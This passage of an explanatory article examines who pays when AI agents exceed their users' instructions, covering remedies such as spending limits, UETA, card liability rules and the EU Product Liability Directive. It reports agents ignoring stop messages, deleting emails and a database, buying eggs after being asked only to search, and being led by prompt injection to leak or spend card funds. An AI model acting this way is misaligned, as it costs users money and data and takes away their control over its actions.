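| Spending limit | Would have blocked the order if set below $31.43 | No help | No help |
| Reliable stop button | Little help, since Fowler had walked away | Little help, since he found out afterwards | Would have saved many emails from the trash |

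Restricting the agent to drafts is the only remedy in the table that would have prevented all three. Yue could have given the agent permission to read her email but not to change it. Fowler could have kept the agent logged out, or removed his saved cards first. But somebody then has to carry out the final step, and a person who must delete 500 emails by hand may decide not to use an agent.

Delaying an agent's actions can save the user from having to fix a mistake, if the delay is long enough for her to notice it. Gmail can hold an outgoing message for up to 30 seconds, which helps someone who spots a mistake as she clicks "Send". Someone who leaves an agent running for the afternoon would need a delay of several hours and a list of the pending actions. Most emails could wait that long, but a popular conference could sell out before the agent's registration goes through.

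A backup protects data only if the agent can't delete it too. The user should also know how to restore it without asking the agent, whose answer may be wrong, as it was for Lemkin. Vanlightly describes a similar case a few days later, in which Google's Gemini CLI, an agent that takes typed commands, deleted the files of someone who was trying it out.

A spending limit can stop a mistake the user didn't foresee. Fowler never expected Operator to buy anything, but a $20 limit on the card would still have stopped the purchase. Using the agent can also run up charges. Before the deletion, Lemkin had spent $607.70 in three and a half days on top of his $25 monthly plan with Replit.

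A stop button should cut off the agent's access, whatever the model is doing. Yue's instructions to stop were ordinary messages. According to Tom's Hardware, readers told her that OpenClaw has a built-in command for stopping it, which is a message containing only the word "stop". If they were right, "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW" may have failed because they contained other words. People in a hurry can't be expected to remember a rule like that. Even a stop button that works perfectly can't recall an email or an order that has already gone out.

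The harness can keep summaries from erasing the user's limits during compaction by storing those limits separately and sending them to the model in full at every step. The model could still violate them.

### When software makes the contract

Suppose the conference agent ignores its last instruction and submits a non-refundable $209 registration on the work card. If the organisers won't cancel it, the loss has to fall on the user, her employer, the card company, the organisers or the company that made the agent.

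Every US state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law from 1999, according to the law firm Proskauer. It defines an "electronic agent" as a program that acts without a person reviewing each action. Under *Section 14* of the Massachusetts Legislature's version, electronic agents can form a contract with each other "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did, and an electronic agent can also form a contract with a person.

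The user can't escape a purchase merely because software clicked "Submit". Under the official comments on UETA, an electronic agent is a tool, and whoever employs it is generally responsible for the results because a tool has no will of its own. But the drafters foresaw programs that could learn and act autonomously, and left courts free to interpret the definition of "electronic agent" accordingly.

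A federal law, the E-SIGN Act, also recognises contracts made through electronic agents, but only if the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". It doesn't specify when an action the person had forbidden is attributable to her. In its August ruling on Perplexity's Comet, the Ninth Circuit treated an AI agent as a tool of its user, but it was interpreting a hacking law and decided nothing about contracts.

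UETA also has a rule for correcting errors. Someone who makes a mistake while dealing with another party's software can cancel the result if that software gave her no chance to prevent or correct the mistake. She also has to meet three conditions:

1. She promptly tells the other party about the error and that she didn't intend to be bound.
2. She takes reasonable steps to return what she received, or destroys it if the other party asks.
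3. She hasn't used it or benefited from it.

This rule covers errors "made by the individual", such as typing 11 tickets instead of one on a form with no review page, so it fits an agent's mistake badly. A lawyer could argue that the agent is merely a tool, so its errors count as the user's own. But most checkouts show a summary before payment, and a court might decide that this gave the user a chance to correct the order, even though only the agent saw it.

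Without that rule, she would have to rely on the ordinary law of mistake. A buyer who is the only one mistaken can usually cancel only in limited circumstances, for example if the seller knew or should have known about the error. In one of Proskauer's invented cases, an agent asked for two boxes of "101 Dalmatians" dog food orders 101 two-packs. A shop might have reason to question that order, but the organisers would have no reason to question one $209 ticket, since they never saw the $200 limit.

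Proskauer also raises a harder case, in which a developer programs an agent to favour shops that have a deal with the developer. UETA's comments trace a machine's intention to its "programming and use", which assumes that the developer and the user want the same thing. A user who overpaid because of the agent's bias would have a better argument for making the developer pay, though Proskauer doubts a small conflict of interest would be enough.

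### Disputing the charge

Even if the contract binds the user, she may still be able to dispute the payment. Under US rules, a credit card holder generally owes no more than $50 for unauthorised charges, and owes nothing if someone without authority ordered over the internet using only the details printed on the card.

The protection is much weaker when the cardholder gave somebody permission to use the card. If she lets a relative or co-worker use her credit card and that person exceeds the permission, she has to pay, according to *Comment for 1026.12* in the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) official interpretation of the credit card rules. With a debit card, she is "fully liable" in the same situation, according to the CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions*. In both cases, she is not liable for further charges once she tells the bank that the person no longer has permission, so she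 should do this immediately if an agent starts buying things.

Those rules are settled for people, but the debit rules define a "person" as a human being or an organisation, and an AI agent is neither. One could compare the agent to the co-worker, or treat it as a tool and the purchase as the user's own, and she would pay in either case. She might instead argue that the AI company made the payment without authority, but this reading, the most favourable to her, is also the least certain.

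| What happened | Credit card | Debit card |
|---|---|---|
| A thief used the card's details | Unauthorised, so she owes $50 at most | Unauthorised, and her share depends on how soon she reports it |
| A co-worker allowed to spend $200 spent $209 | She pays | She pays |
| An agent allowed to spend $200 spent $209 | Probably the same, by analogy | Probably the same, by analogy |
| An agent told only to search bought something | Her best argument, since she authorised no purchase | A weaker argument, since giving someone the means to pay can be enough |

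Fowler would have been in the last row. The credit card rule concerns someone who has "authority to make credit transactions", and Fowler had authorised only a search. A bank could reply that he had logged the agent in to an account with a saved card, so the agent appeared to have his permission. He also received the eggs, and a charge isn't unauthorised if the cardholder benefited from it.

The conference user has another problem because the card is for work. Federal rules limit an employee's liability when somebody else misuses her company credit card, but not when she misuses it herself. If the agent's charge counts as hers, those rules wouldn't stop her employer from recovering the money from her. The debit rules don't cover business accounts.

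Credit cardholders can also complain to the card company about goods or services if the seller won't resolve the problem. This would help if the conference never took place, but it does little when the organisers have supplied exactly what the agent ordered.

If a prompt injection on a web page gets the agent to reveal the user's card number and a thief then uses it, the charge is ordinary fraud. If the injection gets the agent to pay the thief directly, the bank may argue that the user's own agent made the payment. The user could answer that the thief obtained the payment through fraud, but the CFPB's examples involve people who trick a cardholder into giving up a card, not an agent into making a payment.

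Banks have a practical reason to reject these claims, since they usually see the amount and the shop but not the customer's request to the agent. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* quotes Aaron Painter, the chief executive of an identity-checking company, as saying that banks treat an authorised agent's purchases as the customer's responsibility. Painter has a commercial interest in the subject, but his account matches the rule for co-workers. He advises people to give agents a separate account with a small balance. If something goes wrong, they should revoke the agent's access, dispute the charge in writing and keep screenshots.

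The law firm Dickinson Bradshaw (2026) worried about the opposite outcome, in which banks end up paying for agents' mistakes without having planned to. The debit rules require banks to correct "incorrect" transfers as well as unauthorised ones. A customer who allowed less than $200 might argue that a $209 transfer is incorrect. The bank would reply that it transferred the exact amount requested.

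Better records could settle some of these disputes. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) describes how Google's AP2 can show what information each party received. A signed mandate could prove that the $209 charge broke the user's limit, but it wouldn't oblige anyone to repay her. A limit also doesn't cover every choice the agent makes within it. *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* (Wagman, 2026) argues that authorizing an agent to spend does not authorize it to judge.

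### What the companies promise

Proskauer expects courts to look first at the agent provider's terms of service. The terms of early AI gadgets that acted for their owners disclaimed responsibility for what the products did and required users to cover claims against the manufacturer. Such terms may be unenforceable, for instance if a company hides them, a court finds them grossly unfair, or consumer law forbids the disclaimer. Otherwise the user generally carries the risk. Replit's chief executive offered Lemkin a refund, but that offer gives other customers no right to one.

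American Express went further in April 2026, when it promised to protect customers from charges caused by an agent's error. The agent must be registered with the company and send proof of what the customer authorised. Kiplinger wrote in November that this protection was already available, but American Express' *The next generation of commerce* describes it as something the company will offer "in the future". Cardholders should confirm that the protection has started and that their agent qualifies before relying on it.

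Whether AI companies should have to pay is still disputed. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that an enforcement attorney from New York told a banking conference in November that AI companies should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports on researchers who object that nobody currently has to repay such losses. This overstates the law, because a court could refuse to enforce a disclaimer, but it is close to what a user with a $31 claim would experience, since few people would sue over that amount.

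The attorney's position is most convincing when the user stated the limit and the agent broke it, as in Yue's case, because the developer can fix a fault in compaction and the user can't see it. The position is less convincing when the user never mentioned a limit, or gave the agent a card it didn't need. If providers had to pay for every unwanted purchase, they would probably make agents ask for approval more often, and users would be more likely to stop reading the requests.

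### The EU's new rules on defective software

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, makes clear that software, including AI systems, counts as a product. Someone harmed by a defective agent can therefore claim compensation without proving that its developer was careless, but must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. A court can order the developer to disclose evidence. It can also presume a defect or a link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right. The developer can't exclude this liability in its terms.

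The directive covers injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data that the victim doesn't use professionally. It doesn't cover a purely financial loss. Incidents like the three above would therefore have had different outcomes, even if they had happened in the EU under the new rules:

| Loss | Would the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| $31.43 for eggs | No, because the loss is only financial |
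| A company's database | No, because the data is professional |
| Personal emails | Possibly, if they were permanently lost |
| $209 for a conference ticket | No, because the loss is only financial |

A claim over the emails would face another obstacle, because the directive exempts free, open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Whether OpenClaw is exempt would depend on how its makers supply it. Courts will also have to decide when an agent is defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect. A developer could argue that nobody expects an agent to be right every time, but that defence would be weak if the agent ignored orders to stop.

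An older rule is more useful for unwanted purchases. Consumers in the EU and the UK can cancel most online purchases of goods within 14 days without giving a reason, so they don't have to show whether they or the agent made the mistake. The exceptions include food that spoils quickly and leisure events on a fixed date. Only people buying for private purposes have this right, so someone registering for a work conference on her employer's card probably doesn't, and would have to depend on the organisers' refund policy.
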